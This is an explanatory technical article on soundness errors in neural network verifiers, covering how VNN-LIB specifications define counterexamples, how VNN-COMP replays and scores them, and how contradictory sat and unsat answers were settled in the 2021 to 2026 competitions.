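# Soundness errors in neural network verifiers, and how counterexamples settle conflicting answers

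## What a verifier claims and how a claim can be false

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a certain property for every input in a given set. The usual property is robustness. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly should keep that label when each pixel shifts by some small amount. A verifier analyzes all the shifted images together, whereas a test suite can only try a sample of them. When the verifier succeeds, its answer counts as a theorem about the network, so developers of autonomous vehicles, robots and other safety-critical systems are interested in these tools.

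The theorem is sometimes false, because verifiers are intricate programs that do a lot of delicate arithmetic. Elsaleh and Katz (2023) point out in *DelBugV* that several verifiers contradicted each other or returned incorrect counterexamples at the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and is a main source of evidence on verifier errors, because many tools run there on the same problems. To decide which of two conflicting answers to believe, we need to know exactly what each one means.

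### The problem and the four answers

A verification problem consists of a network f, which turns one list of numbers (pixel values, say) into another (one score per class), a set C of allowed inputs, and a condition on the outputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, express the condition through a single number h(x), computed from the network's output on x. The task is then to prove that

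h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

For robustness, C contains every input that differs from a reference input x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h(x) is positive everywhere in C, the label never changes there. A counterexample is an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0.

In VNN-COMP, a verifier is given an instance, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network, a specification and a time limit. The network comes in ONNX, a common file format for trained models. The specification comes in VNN-LIB, a small language of assertions about input and output values. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, rather than the property to be proved, by listing the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. The verifier has to determine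 whether any input makes all the assertions true at once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this meaning for the new version of the language. The specification is therefore satisfiable if the network violates the property, and unsatisfiable ("unsat") if the property holds.

| Answer | What it asserts | Other words for it |
|---|---|---|
| sat | At least one allowed input violates the property | violated, falsified, non-robust |
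| unsat | No allowed input violates the property | holds, verified, robust |
| unknown | Nothing: the verifier stopped without deciding | |
| timeout | Nothing: the time limit ran out first | |

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how these answers come about. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers by zero:

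- x lies between −1 and 1
- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The output is simply the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 at both ends of the interval. Suppose somebody wants to prove that y stays below 0.9. The assertions in the VNN-LIB file would be these, with X0 for the input and Y0 for the output:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y0 0.9))
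```

The input x = 1 makes all three true, so the correct answer is sat. If we replace 0.9 with 1.1, no input satisfies them all and the correct answer becomes unsat.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it answers unsat only when no counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use essentially these definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Either property is easy to satisfy alone. A program that always answers unknown is sound, and one that always answers unsat is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports "property holds" whenever it finds none. This program is complete because when the property does hold, there is no counterexample to find. But it is unreliable, because the search can miss counterexamples that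 exist.

Some papers, such as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), use a stricter definition of completeness, under which a verifier must reach a definite yes or no on any instance, given enough time. Many useful verifiers are incomplete by design and return unknown on some true properties, a limitation the user can see. But an unsound verifier can return unsat on an instance that has a counterexample, and nothing in the output distinguishes this false certificate from a real proof.

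The word "sound" in a paper usually refers to the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues stress that the program people run can have bugs even when the design it implements is rigorous.

### Where a mistake can enter

Most leading verifiers combine two techniques. The main one is bound propagation. The verifier starts with the limits on the input and works layer by layer, computing limits that each neuron's value must stay within, until it has limits on the output. If even the worst output within those limits is acceptable, the property holds.

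The crudest version tracks a separate interval for each neuron. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y stays below 1.1, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can never both be at 1. A verifier that used only intervals would answer "unknown".

Better methods carry straight lines through the network instead of plain numbers. Wang and colleagues describe how this works for a ReLU whose incoming value z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l is at least zero, the neuron passes z through unchanged. If u is at most zero, the neuron outputs zero. The difficulty is the neuron for which l is negative and u is positive, which the field calls unstable, because its behaviour has a kink inside the range. There the verifier encloses the kinked function between two straight lines.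 The lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Both neurons of the toy network receive values between −1 and 1, so for each of them the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. Put x and −x in the place of z:

- h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
- h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

The terms in x cancel in the sum, leaving y ≤ 1. This is the best possible bound, and it proves that y stays below 1.1. It does not settle whether y stays below 0.9, so the verifier has to keep working or look for a counterexample.

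When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one part where z is at least zero and one where z is negative. The neuron is linear within each part, so the bounds there tend to be tighter. The verifier keeps splitting the parts on which it hasn't yet proved the property, and may answer unsat once it has proved the property on every part. In the toy network, a single split on the sign of x gives y = x on one side and y = −x on the other, and even interval arithmetic then finds the limit of 1.

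A bound that is higher than necessary doesn't affect soundness, but it slows the verifier or leaves the instance undecided. A bound below the true maximum can produce a false certificate, and much of the research in the field tries to push bounds down towards that maximum. A verifier that uses branch and bound can also go wrong by losing one of the parts. Suppose the allowed inputs run from −1 to 0.5 and the property is again "y stays below 0.9". On the non-negative part y is at most 0.5, so a verifier that lost the negative part would answer unsat, although y equals 1 at x = −1.

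### A wrong certificate and a right one from the same fault

Suppose a verifier drops the constant terms from the upper lines. It then adds h₁ ≤ 0.5x and h₂ ≤ −0.5x and gets y ≤ 0.

When asked whether y stays below 0.9, the verifier answers unsat because 0 is less than 0.9. Anyone can show that this certificate is false by running the network on the counterexample x = 1, which gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.

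The same verifier also answers unsat when asked whether y stays below 1.1. This answer is correct, so no counterexample exists to refute it. But the derivation still relies on the bound y ≤ 0, which is false for every allowed input except x = 0. The reasoning is therefore unsound, even though the result contains no soundness error. Someone who could see the bound could disprove it by running the network on x = 1, but the answer "unsat" alone doesn't reveal the mistake. Agreement with other verifiers would only make the derivation seem more reliable.

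Experiments give some evidence that faults can go unnoticed in this way. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged two working verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and ran them on four versions of a small convolutional network, using instances known to have counterexamples. In one experiment they shrank the input region and the bounds on the intermediate layers by a chosen fraction, and in another they discarded a chosen fraction of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. False certificates appeared only when the shrinkage reached 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network and the verifier, or when the share of discarded subproblems reached 38 to 45 percent. These are very large faults, and smaller ones also made the reasoning invalid. Presumably the damaged verifiers often ran out of time before completing a bad proof, since the instances are hard even for intact ones. The absence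 of wrong answers on a set of test instances is weak evidence that every step inside a verifier is valid.

### Kinds of fault

The error is mathematical if the derivation on paper already omits the constant terms, in which case even flawless code will reproduce it, and an implementation error if the derivation is right but the program drops them. Zhou and colleagues traced false certificates from both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to an implementation error in auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to compute bounds. The code relied on an unstated assumption that the windows of an average-pooling layer always sit side by side, without gaps or overlap.

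A fault can also come from an external solver. Some verifiers pass part of the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, and Szász and colleagues warn that such solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

A verifier may also misread the specification file and correctly prove the wrong statement. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools accepted subtly different languages as a result. Version 2.0, announced in December 2025, has a formal grammar (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), but a grammar does not prevent every error. A robustness specification lists alternatives (class 2 beats the correct class, or class 3 does, and so on), and an unsat answer is right only if every alternative is impossible. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Neural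 Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that a popular verifier mishandled such alternatives and returned false unsat answers. They worked with its developers, who have since corrected the bug.

Finally, rounding can make a claim false. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with finite precision, so a proof about one need not hold for the other.

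### Why the two definite answers are so unequal

All these faults can corrupt both sat and unsat answers, but the consequences are very different because the two answers require different checks.

A verifier that answers sat also returns a counterexample. Anyone can check it without access to the verifier, by confirming that the input lies in the allowed set and running the network on it once to see whether the output is forbidden. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the input, so even a verifier with many bugs can return a counterexample that is demonstrably valid. Borderline cases, where rounding decides the outcome, are harder to settle.

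An unsat answer is a statement about every input in the set. There are infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1, so a million runs of the toy network with y below 1.1 would not prove that y will be below 1.1 on the next run. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but for an image with thousands of pixels there are still far too many to check. Running the network can therefore refute an unsat answer, but it cannot confirm one for any network of realistic size.

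A wrong sat answer tends to be short-lived, while a wrong unsat answer survives until someone produces a counterexample, which may never happen. In VNN-COMP 2023, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. Zhou and colleagues recount that no participating tool could falsify any instance of it. Another verifier, Marabou, reported that it had verified all of them. This result looked outstanding but later turned out to be unsound, because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. At the time, nobody had a counterexample to challenge it with.

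Troxell and colleagues observe that when a network violates its property, an ordinary search for adversarial inputs often finds a violation quickly. On most of the remaining instances, a verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists, and the benchmarks the field has relied on generally come without known correct answers. When every tool either reports unsat or times out, the competition assumes that the verifiers are sound and treats the property as true. The unsat answers that matter most to a user, those on hard instances that only one tool could solve, therefore have the least independent support. If one of them is false, it can lead someone to believe that an unsafe network is safe. Unless the verifier also supplies a proof certificate, a record of its derivation that a separate program can check, an outsider's best way to overturn such an answer is to find a counterexample.

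## Writing down a counterexample and replaying it

A verifier that answers sat has to hand over its counterexample in a form that other software can read. In VNN-COMP this is a text file whose format, according to Ladner and colleagues, resembles VNN-LIB. It contains the verdict, followed by a value for every input and every output. Take the toy network again, which computes the absolute value of x, and the specification whose forbidden outputs are those of 0.9 or more. A file for the counterexample x = 1 could look like this:

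```
sat
((X0 1.0)
 (Y0 1.0))
```

The file for an image network has the same structure, with one entry per input value. The file for VGGNet16, an image classifier in the 2026 competition, has about 150,000 entries.

### The check in order

To test the file, a checker also needs the network and the specification. It works through four steps:

1. Parse the file. The checker reads the verdict and assigns each value to its input variable.
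2. Test the inputs. It puts the values into the input constraints of the specification. Here −1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 holds.
3. Run the network. It feeds the inputs to the reference runtime, the fixed software on which the organisers replay every submission. VNN-COMP uses ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX models. For x = 1 it returns y = 1.
4. Test the outputs. It puts the computed output into the output constraints. Here 1 ≥ 0.9 holds, so the counterexample is valid.

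Suppose a tool submits x = 1.2 instead. The network returns 1.2, which passes the output test because it is above 0.9, but the input is outside the allowed interval, so it is not a counterexample. If the tool submits x = 0.5, the input is allowed, but the output is 0.5, which fails the output test. If the file contains no value for x, the checker has nothing to run, and VNN-COMP counts the sat answer as incorrect.

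When a specification lists alternatives, a counterexample needs to satisfy only one of them.

Except in the borderline cases discussed below, an input that passes the check proves that the instance has a counterexample and that every unsat answer to it is false. A failure rules out only the submitted input. On the toy instance, for example, x = 0.5 fails the check even though x = 1 is a counterexample.

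### Why the organisers ignore the reported output

The third step makes the Y0 line in the file redundant, but the competition's rules still asked tools to report outputs. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2023 some files contained no outputs, and others contained outputs that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed for the same inputs. The rules were ambiguous about such files. The organisers discarded all reported outputs and judged each counterexample by its inputs and the recomputed outputs. They did the same in 2026.

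A good argument for this is that the input determines the output, so a reported output adds nothing to the claim that the network violates its property. If the checker relied on the reported output, a faulty verifier's incorrect counterexample could pass the check. For example, a tool that miscalculates the toy network might submit x = 0.5 with y = 0.95, which together satisfy every assertion in the specification. Conversely, a file with x = 1 and y = 0 contains a valid counterexample even though its reported output is wrong. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since made this view part of the standard, with Roy and colleagues defining a satisfying assignment as values for the inputs only.

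A wrong output is evidence of a fault in the tool that reported it. The tool may have a harmless bug in the code that writes the counterexample file, or it may have analysed a different function from the one in the ONNX file. In the second case its unsat answers are suspect too, so the organisers lose useful evidence when they discard the outputs.

Brix and colleagues also published the ranking that would have resulted if verifiers had lost points for missing or incorrect outputs. The table compares this ranking with the official result. The official totals are the sums of the published benchmark scores, and all figures are rounded.

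| Verifier | Official place | Official score | Place with output penalties | Score with output penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 931 | 1 | 831 |
| Marabou | 2 | 594 | 2 | 532 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 585 | 5 | 277 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 547 | 3 | 470 |
| nnenum | 5 | 442 | 4 | 442 |
| NNV | 6 | 176 | 6 | 176 |
| FastBATLLNN | 7 | 100 | 7 | 100 |

PyRAT would have lost more than half its score and dropped two places. The ranking does not separate missing outputs from wrong ones, so PyRAT's files may only have been incomplete. Marabou would have stayed second, even though 100 of its official points came from the vision transformer benchmark, where its unsat answers later turned out to be unsound. A stricter rule about counterexample files could not have caught those answers, because unsat answers don't come with a counterexample file.

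### How a tolerance can create a counterexample

The checker described so far compares numbers exactly. But the verifier and the reference runtime compute with finite precision, so they can get slightly different outputs for the same input. A counterexample that only just violates the property in one program may satisfy it in the other. Before 2026, VNN-COMP dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a fixed margin.

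However, a margin can turn an unsat problem into a sat one. Suppose a counterexample is an input between −1 and 1 for which y ≥ 1.00005. The toy network's output never exceeds 1, so no counterexample exists and the correct answer is unsat. But if the checker allows a margin of 0.0001, it accepts x = 1, which gives y = 1 and misses the threshold by 0.00005.

It gets worse if the margin also applies to the inputs. With a margin t and a threshold c, the checker accepts any x for which

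−1 − t ≤ x ≤ 1 + t and y ≥ c − t.

The largest output on the widened interval is 1 + t, so an acceptable x exists whenever c ≤ 1 + 2t, but a true counterexample exists only when c ≤ 1. With t = 0.0001, the checker would accept false counterexamples for every threshold c above 1 and up to 1.0002.

In this example the two margins contribute equally, but a steeper network magnifies the input margin. If the toy network multiplied its output by 1,000, the true maximum would be 1,000. An input of 1.0001 would give 1,000.1, which exceeds that maximum by 0.1, a thousand times the input margin.

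One verifier can now prove that y ≤ 1 and answer unsat while another submits x = 1 and answers sat. Ladner and colleagues point out that both could in principle count as correct, since the first has solved the original problem and the second the relaxed one. But the specification file contains only the original problem. If the organisers follow their rules for disagreements and let the accepted counterexample decide, the verifier with the correct proof would lose points.

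### The 2026 rule

For the 2026 competition the organisers removed the tolerance on the inputs altogether and limited what a tolerance on the outputs can achieve. They replay each submitted input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0 under Python 3.12. The replay runs on the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose for the competition, even if the verifier itself used a graphics processor. The result falls into one of these classes:

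| Inputs | Outputs from the reference runtime | Class | Effect on the sat answer | Counts against unsat answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the constraints exactly | Satisfy the constraints exactly | CORRECT | Full points | Yes |
| Satisfy the constraints exactly | Satisfy them only with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | Full points | No |
| Any other case | | INCORRECT | Penalty | No |

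On the toy network, x = 1 is CORRECT for the threshold 0.9 and CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE for the threshold 1.00005. In the second case, the tool that submits x = 1 and the tool that proved the property both get full points. The input x = 1.00005 would satisfy the second threshold exactly, but it is INCORRECT because it lies outside the allowed interval.

It makes sense to treat inputs and outputs differently because a tool chooses the input it submits and can keep it within the limits, but cannot control how the reference runtime rounds when computing the output. Tool authors still need to take some care with the exact input test. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a tool that sets a pixel to an upper limit of 0.1 and writes out its 32-bit value in full could exceed the limit if the checker compares the two numbers in higher precision. Moving each input slightly inside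 its limits avoids the problem, provided that the moved input still violates the property.

The middle class is effectively an abstention. Suppose the threshold is exactly 1, so that x = 1 is a true counterexample, but the runtime of a more complicated network with the same maximum returns 0.9999999 because of rounding. It would be unfair to penalise the tool that found this input, but the checker can't distinguish this case from the one with the threshold 1.00005, where no counterexample exists. The organisers therefore give credit for the sat answer but don't count it as evidence against any other tool.

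Judging by the published counts, this happened in 2026. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark, 34 with unsat and 16 with sat. Two other verifiers, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each received credit for 17 sat answers, so each must have answered sat on at least one instance that α,β-CROWN had declared unsat. Yet no tool received a penalty on this benchmark. Under the rule, this is possible only if the counterexample passed with tolerance and not exactly. So the organisers gave credit for two contradictory answers, and the counts don't show which one was right.

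The compromise can cause scoring errors in both directions. A tool can get full points for a wrong sat answer if it comes within 0.0001 of a violation, and a real counterexample that rounding pushes just over the boundary cannot be used to refute a false certificate. The size of the margin is also somewhat arbitrary, because it is absolute. If we multiply the toy network's output and the threshold 1.00005 by 1,000, the verification problem is essentially the same, but x = 1 now misses the threshold by 0.05, and the answer that got full points now gets a penalty.

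Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't solve the underlying problem. The fixed runtime computes in finite precision, so its output can differ from that of the real-number function that many verifiers analyse. Fixing the versions makes the verdict on a borderline counterexample reproducible within the competition, but the verdict still depends on the software that computed it.

### Agate and the difference between a bad witness and a false proof

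A counterexample that fails the check is an invalid witness, which is an error in a sat answer rather than a false certificate. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for either error, so a table of penalties can be misleading about which kind a tool made.

A count of a verifier's incorrect results can be misleading because it may include invalid counterexamples as well as "proofs" of false properties. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results from Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver. The next highest number was 94, for NeuralSAT. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug in Agate's counterexample post-processor, presumably the code that turns whatever the search finds into a counterexample for the original network, produced invalid witnesses and contributed to the poor result.

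The detailed results fit this explanation well. The organisers accepted 254 unsat answers from Agate and no counterexamples. Most of the penalties come from safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 small sentence-classification problems. The best tools found counterexamples for 662 of them, and Agate received 661 penalties. These counterexamples are easy to find, since SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, found all 662 with a standard gradient-based attack. Agate also ran a simple attack, so it very likely found real counterexamples on most of these instances and then corrupted them when writing the files. Agate scored −97,530 on safeNLP. If all 661 penalties were for sat answers of this kind, it would have scored 8,230 with intact files.

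However, the published total combines all kinds of incorrect result, including sat answers without any counterexample, and does not show how many of the 955 were false unsat answers. Some cases can be settled by counting. The organisers penalise an unsat answer only if somebody produces a valid counterexample:

- On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, no tool produced a counterexample. Agate's one penalty there must be for a sat answer.
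- On ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 62 of 69 instances without a penalty. At most 7 instances can therefore have had a valid counterexample. Agate received 15 penalties, so at least 8 were for sat answers.
- On cgan2026, a benchmark of image-generating networks, α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 8 of 21 instances, again without a penalty. Agate received 18 penalties, so at least 5 were for sat answers.

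These 14 cases are not false certificates, but they suggest that the post-processor was not Agate's only problem. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, those instances have no counterexample that a post-processor could have corrupted, so something earlier in Agate must have treated a harmless input as a violation. Shriver's statement that the bug contributed to the result is consistent with this.

An invalid witness does little harm to a verifier's users, since a failed replay just leaves the instance undecided by that tool. The tool's developers can catch the error earlier by replaying every counterexample before they submit it. Shriver says he has fixed the bug and extended his tests to detect such regressions. The organisers have published their evaluation platform, so teams can now rehearse the whole process on their own servers.

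### Making everyone read the same specification

A replay settles a dispute only if the tool and the checker interpret the specification the same way. Under version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, they might not. Roy and colleagues say that different solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants.

A tool could misread a specification by numbering the variables in the wrong order. Version 1.0 has no notation for rows and columns, so a specification refers to the inputs as X0, X1, X2 and so on, even if the network takes a grid of numbers. In a grid with two rows and three columns, X4 is the middle number of the second row if we count row by row, but the last number of the first row if we count column by column, as MATLAB does. A tool that counts the wrong way analyses the wrong set of inputs. If it answers sat, the replay will probably fail and reveal the mistake. If it answers unsat, there is no counterexample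 to replay, and the tool may have correctly proved a different statement from the one specified.

Strict inequalities can also cause confusion. On the toy network, the condition y > 1 has no counterexample, but y ≥ 1 has two, x = 1 and x = −1. A parser that treats > and ≥ alike will therefore lead to a wrong answer for one of the two conditions.

Version 2.0 makes the author of a specification spell out more. After a line with the version number, the toy specification would read:

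```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.9))
```

The declaration gives each variable a type (here, 32-bit floating-point) and a shape (here, a list with one entry). In the two-by-three grid, X[1,1] refers to the middle number of the second row, because indices start at zero. These declarations let a program check the specification before verification starts. In the toy example, it can reject a reference to X[1], which does not exist. It can also reject a comparison between numbers of different types, or a network whose inputs do not have the declared shape.

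The formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, its exact definition of what a file means, follows the same order as the replay. Given values for the inputs, it first computes every declared variable by evaluating the network, and then it evaluates the assertions. A tool and a checker that both follow the definition will agree on which inputs are allowed and which outputs are forbidden, but they can still disagree about what the network computes, because ONNX has no formal semantics. VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves each version of ONNX to define the meaning of the network. A working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of part of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date. For now, VNN-COMP relies in practice on ONNX Runtime to determine what a network computes. Roy and colleagues therefore stress that anyone who reports a verification result should record the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB.

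The types address a related ambiguity. Version 1.0 had no way to state whether a verifier may reason about real numbers instead of floating-point ones. In version 2.0, an author who writes "real" instead of "float32" explicitly permits this and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network that actually runs. The declaration doesn't make the proof more reliable, but if a floating-point replay contradicts a proof about real numbers, it shows whether the tool should have reasoned about floating-point numbers or the author asked for a weaker guarantee.

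Version 2.0 can also describe properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. One such property is that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A counterexample consists of two inputs, such as −1 and 0 on the toy network, where the output falls from 1 to 0. Under version 1.0, benchmark authors had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file, so the verifier analysed a different file from the one in use. Version 2.0 lets them declare the same network twice and compare the results, and the checker can replay the counterexample on the original file.

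The language and its tools should reduce misunderstandings. Roy and colleagues checked the language's definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for machine-checked mathematics. They also supply a parser and type checker that teams can use instead of writing their own. Teams that share a parser will read a file the same way, although a bug in the parser would make them all misread it in the same way.

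The transition was only partly complete in 2026. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on the version 1.0 file whenever the newer one contained a construct they didn't support. Two tools could therefore use different files for the same instance. Some teams also still wrote their own parsers, and Agate's did not yet support strict inequalities. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 for the next competition.

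## Deciding between two contradictory answers

In VNN-COMP 2021, a tool that answered sat did not have to supply a counterexample, so when another tool answered unsat on the same instance, the organisers had no counterexample to replay. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) call this an unexpected problem. They considered two ways to settle such disputes, both based only on how many tools gave each answer.

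### Counting answers

Under majority voting, the answer that most tools gave counts as correct. Under "odd one out", an answer counts as incorrect only if exactly one tool gave it and at least two gave the opposite answer. The organisers ignore instances with any other kind of disagreement.

| Answers on one instance | Majority voting | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unsat, 1 sat | The sat answer is wrong | The sat answer is wrong |
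| 3 unsat, 2 sat | Both sat answers are wrong | Nobody gains or loses points |
| 1 unsat, 1 sat | There is no majority | Nobody gains or loses points |
| 1 unsat, no other answer | The unsat answer is correct | The unsat answer is correct |

The choice usually had little effect on the scores, but it mattered for third place, which was between the verifiers OVAL and ERAN. The organisers subtracted each tool's startup time from its runtime before awarding bonuses for speed. With one startup time per tool, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1, and the method of judging disputes could reverse their order. With separate startup times for CPU and GPU runs, ERAN led by 643.4 to 581.8. The organisers awarded both tools third place.

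A gap of 0.9 is much smaller than the penalty for one answer ruled incorrect. Each incorrect answer lost a tool 100 raw points, and the organisers rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the best raw score was 1,910, so one penalty took about 5.2 points off a tool's total.

Bak and colleagues call both methods imperfect because the tool that disagrees may be right. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the tools share code. Suppose three verifiers each give the right answer 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time, but if all three rely on the same faulty library and always fail together, the figure is still 90 percent. The 2021 tools were not independent, since Debona was a fork of VeriNet and five of the twelve entrants used the same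 commercial optimiser, Gurobi.

Both methods also penalize a tool for finding a counterexample that no other tool finds. Suppose four tools drop the constant terms in the toy network and answer unsat when asked whether y can reach 0.9, while a fifth finds x = 1 and answers sat. The fifth tool loses 100 points under either method, although running the network once on x = 1 would prove its answer correct.

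The published scores for verivital, a benchmark of 60 digit-recognition problems, show how much replaying counterexamples could have helped. α,β-CROWN got credit for all 60 answers, 53 unsat and 7 sat. Marabou got credit for 27 unsat and 7 sat answers, and its raw score of −2,260 implies that its other 26 answers were incorrect. α,β-CROWN had answered unsat on those 26 instances, so Marabou must have answered sat. The verifier NNV seems to have wrongly answered unsat on the 7 instances that the others called sat, since its score of −168 fits 53 correct unsat answers and 7 incorrect ones.

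The organisers had to decide all 33 disputes by counting how many tools gave each answer. In 26 of them, Marabou could have produced a counterexample if it was right, and a failed replay would at least have shown that it had no evidence for its answer. In the other 7, NNV's rivals could have produced a counterexample if NNV was wrong, and that would have settled the dispute.

### The burden of proof

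The rules changed the next year. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), when tools disagree, a sat answer counts as correct if and only if the tool that gave it produces a valid counterexample. The organisers also introduced a standard format for counterexamples that year. The rule for disagreements reappears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and in the 2026 rules.

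The table gives the possible rulings with the 2026 scores. It assumes that no other tool has submitted a valid counterexample for the instance.

| Evidence for sat | Does another tool answer unsat? | Sat answer | Unsat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | Yes | +10 | −150 |
| Valid counterexample | No | +10 | |
| Counterexample valid only with the output tolerance | Yes | +10 | +10 |
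| Invalid counterexample | Yes | −150 | +10 |
| No counterexample | Yes | −150 | +10 |
| Invalid or no counterexample | No | −150 | |
| Nobody answers sat | Yes | | +10 |

The number of tools on each side no longer matters. In the toy dispute, the fifth tool now gets 10 points for x = 1 and the other four lose 150 each. If several tools answer sat, the organisers judge each one by its own counterexample file, and one valid file proves every unsat answer wrong. A tool can give the right verdict and still lose 150 points because its counterexample fails. This is very likely how Agate got most of its 661 penalties on safeNLP.

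A tool that answers sat must support it with a counterexample, because the competition doesn't yet require proof certificates for unsat. Without a valid counterexample, the unsat answer is presumed correct, even if only one tool gave it.

### When the ruling and the truth differ

A ruling against unsat is very likely correct because it is based on a counterexample that passed the exact check. A ruling in favour of unsat is much weaker, since it only means that nobody submitted a valid counterexample in time.

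Suppose a tool in the 2022 competition found a real counterexample, but a bug kept it out of the submitted file, and the developers supplied it a week after the results were final. Under that year's scoring, the correct tool would lose 100 points, and a tool that had wrongly answered unsat would keep its 10. A competition needs a deadline, so there is a case for leaving the scores alone. But anyone who uses the instance to test a verifier should relabel it as sat as soon as the late counterexample passes the check, rather than copy the label from the official scores.

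In the 2025 competition, the official scores on safeNLP gave credit to hundreds of pairs of contradictory answers. Kaulen and colleagues scored the same run twice, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They judged counterexamples without tolerance for the official ranking and accepted violations within a margin of 0.000001 for an alternative one. The choice hardly mattered for most tools, but it was decisive for SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples and answers unsat when its search suggests there are none. α,β-CROWN's results on safeNLP were the same under both methods.

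| safeNLP, 1,080 instances | α,β-CROWN | SobolBox, no tolerance | SobolBox, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat answers with credit | 433 | 795 | 413 |
| Sat answers with credit | 647 | 215 | 215 |
| Penalties | 0 | 21 | 403 |
| Raw points | 10,800 | 6,950 | −54,170 |

α,β-CROWN got credit on every instance, and only 433 of its answers were unsat. At least 362 of SobolBox's 795 credited unsat answers must therefore be on instances where α,β-CROWN got credit for sat. One of the two answers is false in each of these cases, yet both earned 10 points.

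The organisers seem to have given credit for counterexamples that passed only with the tolerance, without counting them as evidence against unsat answers. This would explain why α,β-CROWN's sat count didn't change, and they wrote essentially the same treatment into the 2026 rules.

SobolBox was probably wrong on these instances. Two other verifiers, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, got credit for 647 and 645 sat answers on the same benchmark, and SobolBox's method, unlike α,β-CROWN's, cannot prove an unsat answer. Some of the near misses may also come from rounding at the edge of the allowed inputs, with an exact counterexample close by. But the published counts aren't enough to establish that SobolBox was wrong on each instance. Someone would have to search again for counterexamples that pass without any tolerance.

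The tolerance also moved NNV from first place to last on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 200 instances. NNV answered unsat on 190 of them and got 1,900 raw points in the official scoring. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers were penalized and its score fell to −1,140. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. If NNV used this method on CIFAR-100, we should expect some false unsat answers.

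### When it pays to guess unsat

The burden-of-proof rule makes it possible to profit from unsat answers that a tool cannot justify. Suppose a tool has run out of ideas on an instance and can answer either unknown, for 0 points, or unsat. Let p be the probability that unsat is true, and let q be the probability that somebody submits a valid counterexample if it is false. The tool loses 150 points with probability (1 − p)q and gains 10 points otherwise, so the expected score is

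10 · [1 − (1 − p)q] − 150 · (1 − p)q = 10 − 160(1 − p)q.

The expected gain from answering unsat is positive whenever (1 − p)q is less than 1/16. If somebody always finds the counterexample (q = 1), the probability p that the property holds must exceed 93.75 percent. But if q is only 0.1, the expected gain is still 0.4 points at p = 0.4, so the tool should answer unsat even though the property is probably false.

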